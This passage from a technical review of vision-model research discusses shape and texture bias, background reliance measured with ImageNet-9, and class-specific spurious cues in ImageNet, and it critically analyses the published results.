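Their main validation has a similar weakness. Before testing, they predicted that four of the training methods would increase shape preference and that adversarial training would not. The results from REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, and they took this as evidence that it measures correctly. But the test is supposed to find out whether these methods increase the use of shape. If self-supervised learning mostly weakens texture recognition, as the separate scores suggest, a test that showed no gain in shape use would not be wrong. Agreement among human participants is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on a theory about networks.

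### ViTs and the hybrids with local processing

Kim and colleagues also tested three transformer designs, each in a small and a larger version. A plain ViT compares patches across the whole image from the first layer. Swin restricts attention to windows that shift from layer to layer, so information spreads gradually. CMT uses convolution for nearby detail and attention for the whole image.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | ImageNet accuracy |
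|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 | 78.6% |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 | 82.9% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 83.1% |
| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 | 83.3% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 84.5% |

The designs that combine nearby information before distant information recognised shapes better than the plain ViT. CMT, which includes convolution, did best. This is hard to reconcile with Kayyam's view that convolution is a main obstacle to the use of shape. The cue-conflict test again gave different results, with shape preference changing little for CMT and falling for Swin.

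The researchers do not compare these figures with the standard ResNet-50's 0.56, because their transformers trained on mixed images and their standard CNNs did not. The ResNet-50s that did train on mixed images averaged 0.81, higher than either plain ViT, so the comparison would not show that transformers recognise shapes better. In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, a modern ResNet-50 was also about as robust as a ViT.

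Among CNNs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the receptive field, from 0.05 for the smallest BagNet to 0.66 for ResNet-101. However, ResNet-34 was no more sensitive to shape than ResNet-18, although its receptive field is about twice as large. A large receptive field may be necessary for recognising large shapes, but it is not sufficient.

Kim and colleagues then tested two families of ViTs trained on much larger collections. OpenCLIP learned to match about two billion web images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels. All three models in each family favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS. On the cue-conflict images, the preference was significant for every DINOv2 model but for only one OpenCLIP model. The researchers attribute the lack of a consistent preference in OpenCLIP to a flaw in the older cue-conflict test, because they expected captions to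 encourage the use of shape. The result could also mean that OpenCLIP recognises outlines well but doesn't consistently classify by them when the texture comes from a different class.

### Visual anagrams

An object's outline contains both its overall shape and the shapes of its parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested only the arrangement of the parts in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the same pieces can show a wolf or an elephant, depending on how they are arranged.

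The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly. There are nine possible animals, so random guessing would score (1/9)², or 1.2 percent. A model that ignores the arrangement should give both pictures the same answer and fail the pair. BagNets, the networks limited to small patches, scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, so the seams between pieces are unlikely to reveal the correct answer.

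Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. The highest scores came from self-supervised ViTs and ViTs trained with captions, and the best approached the human score. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7 percent. A transformer architecture is not enough for a high score. A supervised ViT scored 23.6 percent, while SigLIP, a caption-trained ViT of the same size, scored 77.8 percent, though their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal (76.4 and 75.0 percent).

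Requiring a model to name both pictures makes such gaps look larger. If its successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 77.8 percent would mean it named about 88 percent of individual pictures correctly, and a score of 23.6 percent would mean about 49 percent.

The pictures also look like paintings, because the prompts used to make them specified black paint on a grey background. A network trained on ImageNet photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf for reasons unrelated to how its parts are arranged, while a model trained on web images has probably seen many paintings. The BagNet control does not rule this out. Testing the models on ordinary paintings of the same animals, with no shared pieces, would show how much of the gap comes from the painted style.

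Doshi and colleagues found evidence inside the networks by restricting attention in DINOv2 one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with neighbours up to two patches away, but hardly changed when the researchers blocked those neighbours and left only distant patches. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a possible reason. DINOv2 preserved the two-dimensional layout of the patches through all its layers, while in a supervised ViT the layout had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer.

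Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest responses all made networks classify cue-conflict images by shape more often, but improved the anagram score little or not at all. The adversarial training result supports Kim and colleagues, who used a very different test.

### Infant vision and wider pooling

Training that imitates infant eyesight improved recognition of overall shape, at least on the scenes whose parts form a larger figure. Lu and colleagues used it to raise ResNet-50's score on these scenes from 8.7 to 36.2 percent. A large ViT reached 17.1 percent, and CLIP reached 16.7 percent with a ResNet-50 and 15.5 percent with a ViT. Other models named the scene instead of the figure on about 60 percent of pictures, compared with 20 percent for the network trained on the infant schedule.

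These results may be compatible with caption-trained models doing well on the anagrams, because the scenes contain a second possible answer. A model may recognise a figure and still name the forest or street that forms it, whereas an anagram has only one object to name at a time. Even a model that is highly sensitive to the arrangement of parts may therefore not base its answer on that arrangement.

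The infant schedule also raised cue-conflict shape bias in eight other architectures, including ViTs, and in networks trained with two self-supervised methods, so its effect is not limited to ResNet-50 or to training with labels. In a related experiment, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), transformers learned from simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity in the eye before birth, rather than from photographs. Their later layers became more sensitive to object contours than to object colours. Scrambling the waves removed this effect.

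A network can also be changed after training, which takes less compute. Max-pooling keeps the largest value among neighbouring positions. Sawada and colleagues spread those positions apart in an ImageNet-trained CNN, so each pooling step covered a wider area, and retrained only the final layer. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 points on traffic signs, but fell by 0.9 points on sketches, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds.

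The researchers interpret this as a shift towards shape. They inferred it from accuracy alone, without a cue-conflict test, and the fall in accuracy on sketches suggests the opposite. The frozen filters had learned to work with closely spaced positions, so the wider spacing may have damaged fine detail. That would make the network worse at recognising dog breeds without making it better at using shape.

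### DINOv3 and other recent backbones

The most relevant test of newer models is *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which examines how 25 ViTs, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, separate an object from its background. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier to label every patch in ordinary photographs as object or background. They then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, keeping the boundary, and applied the classifier without retraining it.

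Using the larger version of DINOv3, the classifier correctly labeled 97.4 percent of patches in ordinary photographs. With random surfaces, most of the 25 models still gave good results, and several lost no accuracy. Their features must therefore contain information about objects that does not depend on familiar textures. In further tests with artificial figures, most models treated enclosed and convex regions as objects, much as people do.

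Larger models did better on most of the tests, and models trained to fill in missing patches did best overall. Networks trained to name ImageNet objects did worst, particularly when flat colours replaced the textures. DeiT III also learned from ImageNet labels but did substantially better than the other supervised models, so training on labels can't fully explain their poor results.

However, the experiment shows what information the features contain and doesn't show whether a network uses it to name an object. The researchers say their method can't support conclusions about higher-level abilities. Hermann and colleagues had already found a ResNet-50 whose features contained far more shape information than its classifications reflected. A DINOv3 backbone might likewise separate a cat with elephant-skin texture from its surroundings by its outline, while a classifier built on it still labels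 the cat "elephant" because of the texture.

### Augmentation, objective, data and architecture

The table sets out the main comparisons and what differed between the networks in each.

| Comparison | Measure | Result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR and supervised training with its alterations | Shape bias | 37.0% and 40.4% | Training objective |
| ResNet-50 with local attention and with convolution | Shape bias | 20.2% and 23.2% | Type of layer |
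| Standard ResNet-50 and plain ViT-B | Shape sensitivity | 0.56 and 0.72 | Architecture, augmentation |
| Supervised ViT and SigLIP | Anagram score | 23.6% and 77.8% | Objective, data, method of obtaining answers |
| Supervised ResNet-50 and CLIP with a ResNet-50 | Figures in scenes | 8.7% and 16.7% | Objective, data |

Augmentation, the alteration of training images, has the best-supported effect. The crop and colour experiments varied augmentation while keeping the network and labels the same, and the infant schedule worked across architectures and objectives. The rise from 21.9 to 40.4 percent in Hermann and colleagues' supervised networks is harder to interpret because the two networks came from different training programs.

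The training objective made only a small difference when Hermann and colleagues held the image alterations constant. But they compared only one self-supervised method with supervised training, using a CNN on ImageNet, so the result may not apply to DINOv2. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance to supervised training moved networks markedly towards shape on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. If this holds for larger models, captions could themselves increase the use of shape, apart from any effect of the number of images that come with them.

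The effect of data scale remains largely unknown. DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SigLIP learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, but their training objectives also differed from those of the supervised networks. Lu and colleagues got a high shape bias from 1.5 million photographs, so larger collections are not necessary. *IRIS* (2026) separates the factors more carefully by comparing OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which has the same loss function but different training images. It finds that the training method matters more than data or architecture. However, it measures how strongly networks respond to edges at particular angles, so the same ranking may not hold for shape bias.

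Architecture clearly matters at the extremes, as BagNets show, but there is little evidence that a ViT uses shape more than a well-trained ResNet-50 simply because it is a ViT. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that three ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generator iGPT) represented textures in similar ways, while a supervised CNN, VGG-19, represented them differently. They suggested that architecture may be the reason. The similarity among the ViTs supports this explanation because the three were trained differently, but none was trained in the same way as the CNN, so training could also explain the difference.

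An experiment could separate the effects of architecture, labels and dataset size by training a ResNet-50 and a ViT on the same images with the same alterations, each with and without labels, and then repeating all four runs on a much larger collection. Until someone does this, a developer who replaces an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with DINOv3 can expect the new model to use shape and texture differently, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from the missing labels, the extra images or the transformer.

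## The ImageNet-9 experiment on image backgrounds

A photograph shows an object's background as well as its shape and texture. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers use the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Later studies have used their test set, ImageNet-9, to compare pretraining methods and architectures.

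Researchers already knew that backgrounds contain useful information. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017) trained some networks on backgrounds alone and others on objects alone. The networks beat people by a large margin when both saw only the background, but people did better when both saw only the object. A network trained on backgrounds has nothing else to learn from, though, so its success doesn't show whether a network trained on whole photographs uses the background.

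### Separating objects from backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each combines 16 to 116 of the original ImageNet classes. Xiao and colleagues merged the classes because they needed photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is, and there were too few of these to keep the original classes separate. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They also made IN-9L, a training set about four times as large that includes photographs without boxes.

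They removed objects by covering or filling the whole bounding box, or by using GrabCut, a program that traces the object's outline inside the box. These methods gave seven altered versions of the dataset.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of the surroundings | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
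| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From an image of the next class on the list |

The researchers filled each rectangle by repeating the largest strip of background beside it. They avoided neural networks that generate the missing part, because such a network might put an insect in the hole in a picture of a flower. They also checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs and backgrounds that still contained, for example, a second dog.

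### Classifying from the background alone

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three background-only versions. Guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

| Training images | Accuracy on the same kind of image | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Filled rectangle | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Black silhouette | 70.9% | 48.9% |

The paper summarises these results as about 40 to 50 percent accuracy. The network trained on the silhouette version scores much higher on its own test set, probably because the hole has the object's outline. The rectangles also reveal the object's size and proportions. A network trained only on objects against black, with no natural backgrounds, still classified 23.6 percent of the black-rectangle images correctly. Masks in medical images can reveal information in the same way.

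Even so, a network trained only on filled-in backgrounds correctly classified almost half of the ordinary photographs. Backgrounds are clearly informative, at least when there are only nine classes.

### The background gap

To find out whether ordinary classifiers use this information, Xiao and colleagues compared their accuracy on two kinds of pasted image:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

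A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet correctly classified 82.3 percent of objects with a same-class background and 76.3 percent with a random one, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained on IN-9L scored 89.9 and 75.6 percent, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the study's five ImageNet-pretrained networks and from 13 to 22 points across the five trained on IN-9L.

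| Network | Training data | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |

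The same-class images are a control. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can confuse a network whatever the new background shows. The ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points when objects were pasted onto another background of the same class. Comparing ordinary photographs with random-background images would give a loss of 19.9 points, most of which is unrelated to the background's class. Both kinds of pasted image have these flaws, so comparing accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds removes much of their effect.

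The control is imperfect because the classes are broad. A penguin pasted into a treetop from an owl photograph would count as having a same-class background, since both are birds. The gap therefore excludes some of the help a network gets from a species' particular surroundings. With only nine broad classes, the experiment also cannot detect cues tied to a single ImageNet class, such as the anglers' fingers in pictures of tench.

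The two ResNet-50s did about equally well on random backgrounds (76.3 and 75.6 percent), so the table does not show that ImageNet pretraining makes a ResNet-50 cope better with unfamiliar backgrounds. The ImageNet network has the smaller gap because it gained less from a suitable background. Perhaps the pasting itself lowered its accuracy so much that a suitable background could not make up the loss.

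Xiao and colleagues tested two other explanations. ImageNet has finer classes, so they trained networks to distinguish 144 classes instead of nine, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. ImageNet is also larger, but training on more images of the nine classes did not noticeably reduce the gap, and they left the difference unexplained.

### Adversarial backgrounds

A random background is a fairly mild test. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and found that 87.5 percent of objects had at least one background that caused the network to predict the background's class.

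The 87.5 percent figure depends heavily on how many backgrounds the researchers could try. If every background had an independent 1 percent chance of changing the answer, about 207 backgrounds would be enough to change it for 87.5 percent of images. With a single random background, the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L was still right about three times out of four. The figure therefore measures what an attacker could do, and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

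Some backgrounds misled the network far more often than others. The most misleading background from an insect photograph made the network answer "insect" for 52 percent of the objects that were not insects. If a camera always photographed its subjects in front of a background like that, the network's error rate would be much higher than its average across backgrounds.

### How many images need their background

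Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35 percent of test images require their background, meaning that a network classified them correctly as ordinary photographs but incorrectly when the background was replaced with a random one.

The 35 percent comes from a network trained on the smaller dataset, with an accuracy of 86.0 percent on ordinary photographs. For the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, the published accuracies put the equivalent figure between 20.7 and 24.4 percent. The lower limit is the drop in accuracy from 96.3 percent on ordinary photographs to 75.6 percent on random-background images, and the upper limit is the share of random-background images that the network got wrong. The more accurate network therefore needs the background for fewer images.

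"Require" is also a strong word for what the test measures, because the network may have been misled by the new background rather than hindered by the loss of the old one. Some of the errors also come from pasting the object onto another background. The weaker network's accuracy fell by 32 points between ordinary photographs and random backgrounds, but 12 of those points were already lost on backgrounds from the same class.

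### Training on random backgrounds

If the background no longer predicts the label, learning to use it does not help a network classify the training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images and compared it with networks trained on the other versions of the dataset.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Next-class background |
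|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 18 points and closed the gap, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points.

Most of this loss probably comes from the pasting, and little from ignoring the background. The network in the middle row was trained on same-class backgrounds and could still use them, but it also lost 11 points on ordinary photographs. Both networks had learned only from pasted images. The loss might be much smaller with better cut-outs, or with a mixture of pasted and ordinary photographs.

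A network may not need new features to rely less on backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 can reduce this reliance. Much of it must therefore come from how the final layer weights the features, as Mummadi and colleagues found for shape.

### Why better models can use backgrounds more and lose less

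More accurate ImageNet networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found both patterns in 32 networks. They covered the object in each image with a white patch and had the networks choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-18 was right on 0.89 percent of these images, and the strongest network, which was trained on a far larger dataset than ImageNet, was right on 5.88 percent. Stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the background was replaced with white or a texture.

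These findings are compatible because a background only matters when the object has not already settled the answer. Suppose a network recognises a share $p$ of objects on any background, and a suitable background rescues a share $b$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,b$$

A weak network with $p = 0.70$ and $b = 0.20$ has a gap of 6 points. A stronger network with $p = 0.90$ and $b = 0.40$ is twice as good at using the background, but its gap is only 4 points because it makes far fewer errors that the background could correct.

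The same formula gives a second way to compare networks, by dividing the gap by the error rate on random backgrounds to get $b$, the rescue rate. For the two ResNet-50s of Xiao and colleagues, $b$ is 25 percent with ImageNet pretraining and 59 percent with IN-9L training. This measure is rough, since some objects are easier to recognise on the random background, but it helps when the networks differ in accuracy.

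### Pretraining method with a fixed architecture

The best comparison of pretraining methods is in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021). It uses a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs throughout, so neither the architecture nor the image collection can explain differences between the methods. All three self-supervised methods learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph. BYOL predicts the features of one copy from those of the other, SwAV assigns both copies to the same cluster, and MoCo-v2 matches the copies while separating them from copies of other photographs.

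| Pretraining | Random background | Gap | Rescue rate | Gap after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78.9% | 7.3 | 35% | not reported |
| BYOL | 79.6% | 6.6 | 32% | 9.1 |
| SwAV | 71.3% | 10.9 | 38% | 11.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | 70.7% | 11.1 | 38% | 10.0 |

Training without labels did not reduce the use of backgrounds. SwAV and MoCo-v2 had larger gaps than the supervised network, and so did BYOL after longer training. The rescue rates differed much less, so most of the difference in the gaps reflects how well each network recognised objects on unhelpful backgrounds. The methods also used different image alterations and training lengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training without labels.

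A likely reason is that two copies of one photograph usually share a background, so a network can easily match the copies by matching the background. Ryali and colleagues therefore changed the backgrounds of some copies during pretraining. For MoCo-v2, they also added images that had the same background but a different object, which the network had to keep apart. This reduced its gap from 11.1 to 3.8 points and raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.7 to 94.2 percent, so relying less on backgrounds does not have to lower accuracy. SwAV improved much less, and its gap stayed at 9 points or more.

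### Architecture with similar pretraining data

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared architectures that had all been trained first on ImageNet-21k, which is larger and has many more classes, and then on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | Type | Random background | Gap | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | CNN | 76.2% | 7.0 | 29% |
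| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 90.4% | 3.5 | 37% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 88.0% | 4.3 | 36% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 86.5% | 4.5 | 33% |

Neither measure separates CNNs from transformers. Comparing only the first and third rows would suggest that transformers rely less on backgrounds, but ConvNeXt-B, a CNN of about the same size as the two transformers, has the smallest gap. The networks rank differently by rescue rate, and the old ResNet-50 gains least from a suitable background. The networks also had different training recipes, which Pinto and colleagues left unchanged so that each would perform at its best.

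Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, argue that architecture does matter. They compared transformers trained only on ImageNet with a BiT ResNet-50, then trained a second BiT with the same image alterations used for the transformers. The alterations improved BiT's accuracy on changed backgrounds but widened its gap, which is reasonable evidence that they don't explain the transformers' smaller gaps. However, other parts of the training may have differed, and the study didn't include a modern CNN like ConvNeXt.

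Results also vary within the ResNet family. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a ViT did better on ImageNet-9 than BiT, which is a modified ResNet, but worse than an original ResNet-50. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that ViTs were better than CNNs at classifying from the background but lost less accuracy when the background was missing. Sehwag and colleagues found the same combination in stronger networks, so it may reflect the strength of the models as much as their architecture.

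### CLIP on unusual backgrounds

CLIP also uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water backgrounds but 70.1 percent of those on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1 percent on land and 90.5 percent on water. All the birds are cut-outs, so pasting alone cannot explain the differences.

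Real photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimals divides animal photographs into an easy group with common backgrounds and a hard group with less common ones, and CLIP does worse on the hard group. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the difference remains when grey replaces the background, so it can't be due to the background alone. The animals in the hard group may themselves be harder to recognise, for instance because of their pose.

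Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the cause of each error. They hid sets of image patches from CLIP, measured which ones most affected its answer, and checked whether these lay on the object or the background. Only about 7 percent of the errors on CounterAnimals came from the background, and the share was almost the same in both groups. Many more came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

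But when they used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of scene, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. The two results measure different things. The 24 points may overstate the background's effect, because editing can damage the object as well as change the scene. The 7 percent may understate it, because a background can change a close decision even when the object has more influence on the answer.

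It is also unclear whether captions change how much a model uses backgrounds. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that models trained with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images, and that both were much less robust than the original CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's general robustness comes from its training images. The tests covered sketches, unusual views and other changes, but not swapped backgrounds.

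### Semantic distance between object and scene

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching the object or not. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measures the effect of increasing the mismatch. It tests 35 models on 953,862 images that combine objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 260 backgrounds.

Their measure of distance comes from the final layers of trained classifiers. It depends on the angle between the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ of two classes:

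$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

They put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them across the networks. For each background, they then ranked the object classes by their distance from the class that had originally appeared on it.

Accuracy was 14.5 points lower on average for the farthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, and the gap ranged from 9 to 19 points in individual models. CNNs, ViTs and CLIP all showed it. The design of the final layer helps to explain the gap, because features of the sea that raise the score for "shark" also raise the scores of classes with similar weights. Those features therefore help a network recognise another sea animal more than a hen.

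The distance measure comes from classifiers, so the result might be circular, but accuracy also fell as distance increased in models that had not contributed to the measure, and when Bersch and colleagues rebuilt it from three self-supervised ViTs. When they used distances from a dictionary of word meanings instead, accuracy dropped and then rose again. "Semantic distance" here therefore means how differently classifiers treat two classes, which may not match how odd a combination looks to a person.

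The researchers also checked for pasting artefacts more thoroughly than the earlier studies. Object size, position and outline varied little with distance. Adjusting for size, position and the difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Differences in colour and brightness at the pasted edge explained almost none of the remaining decline.

Results for individual scenes varied widely around the average. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often human surroundings, such as roads and rooms, while the strongest declines were mostly in natural scenes. This may be because a room is compatible with many kinds of object, but the researchers have not tested this explanation.

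They also tested the models on scenes with the object removed and the hole filled in. Six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. Again, neither CNNs nor ViTs were consistently better. Of all 35 models, the best at this were ConvNeXts, which are CNNs, and BEiTs, which are ViTs trained to fill in missing patches. CLIP and older CNNs such as ResNet did worse.

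Bersch and colleagues examined what one ViT recognised at individual image patches. In some errors, the network recognised the correct object at many patches but still gave another answer. The correct class was among its top five in 98.7 percent of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the first answer with the second corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong. Counting the other errors it also fixed, the rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers chose it on the same images. Better use of the available evidence would solve only part of the problem, because in most of the extra errors at large distances, the network recognised the object at few patches.

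## Class-specific shortcuts in ImageNet and whether they survive fine-tuning

A bird feeder is a strong cue for ImageNet's hummingbird class but useless for almost all the others. An average over many classes, like the background gap, barely reflects such a cue. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore searched ImageNet class by class. They looked only for harmful cues, those that can make a classifier predict a class when nothing of that class is in the picture.

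### How the search found the hummingbird's feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues took the 2,048 pooled features of a ResNet-50, multiplied each by its weight for one class, and kept the products separate instead of adding them up into the class score. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$ and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$, the products are

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the products of all training images in the class. Photographs with a feeder differ from other hummingbird photographs in similar ways, so one component can capture the difference. If $v_l$ is the direction of component $l$, and $\bar\psi_k$ the average of the products over the class, the component adds

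$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l\cdot(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\big)$$

to the score of image $x$, where $\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the class score, so the researchers could measure how many points the feeder component contributed.

To see what a component responded to, they started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. With an ordinary network this would produce noise, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which gives recognisable pictures. The image for one of the hummingbird components showed a feeder and no bird.

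A person then inspected ten components per class, each with its generated picture, the five training photographs that scored highest on it, and heat maps of the regions that mattered. A component counted as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class, the photographs consistently contained that same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Inspecting all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

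About 15 percent of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. Most show no feeder, but these feeders appear in no other class, so every training photograph with one was labeled "hummingbird".

Finally, Neuhaus and colleagues tested the cue on real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. They found many that the robust network and three ordinary ones all classified as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. ImageNet's own test images do not reveal such errors.

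### Spurious ImageNet scores by pretraining and architecture

The researchers turned 100 of the features into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. Every photograph shows the feature without an object of the class. A network's score is an AUC that measures how well its probability for the class separates these photographs from test images of the class. For hummingbirds, a score of 1 means that the network gives every test image of a hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" probability than any photograph of a feeder without one.

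The table compares networks trained only on ImageNet-1k with networks that learned from the larger ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L (CNN) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

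Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped all three, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k undid part of the gain, except in Swin-B, whose score rose from 0.808 to 0.877. ImageNet-21k probably helped because it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network learns to label these objects correctly. More images without such labels do not always help. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, and one trained only on ImageNet-1k scored 0.851. CLIP's ViT-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 0.912. Neither CNNs nor transformers were consistently better.

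The way the photographs were selected weakens comparisons between architectures. A photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it. One of the four was ConvNeXt-B, which could lower the scores of the ConvNeXt family. Because of this filter, the test set also can't be used to estimate how often a network misclassifies an ordinary picture of a feeder. A small check without the filter is more useful for that. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of feeders, flags and canal-side buildings, and the robust ResNet-50 labeled 21 of the 30 as "hummingbird", "flagpole" or "gondola".

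A model can also score high and still make many errors, because the score is based on comparing probabilities, regardless of which class ranks first. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on "quill" but predicted "quill" for more than 70 percent of the pictures showing handwriting without a quill.

Because the contributions add up, Neuhaus and colleagues could also subtract a spurious component's contribution without retraining the model. This raised the robust ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and cut its errors on the 30 unfiltered pictures from 21 to 7, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The score of the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1k rose by just 0.009.

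### The carton watermark and ImageNet-W

Another shortcut comes from the websites ImageNet's pictures came from. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 48 percent of those validation photographs correctly, compared with 76 percent for all classes.

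To test whether networks use watermarks to recognise cartons, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut", to every ImageNet validation image. A network that relies on this shortcut should recognise more cartons and fewer of the other classes.

| Network and training | Images used in (pre)training | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
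| ResNet-50, supervised | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | Stylized-ImageNet | −17.3 | +52 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 (self-supervised) | ImageNet | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-L, supervised | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H, MAE (self-supervised) | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| RegNet, SEER (self-supervised) | 1 billion from Instagram | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 400 million with captions | −4.4 | +12 |

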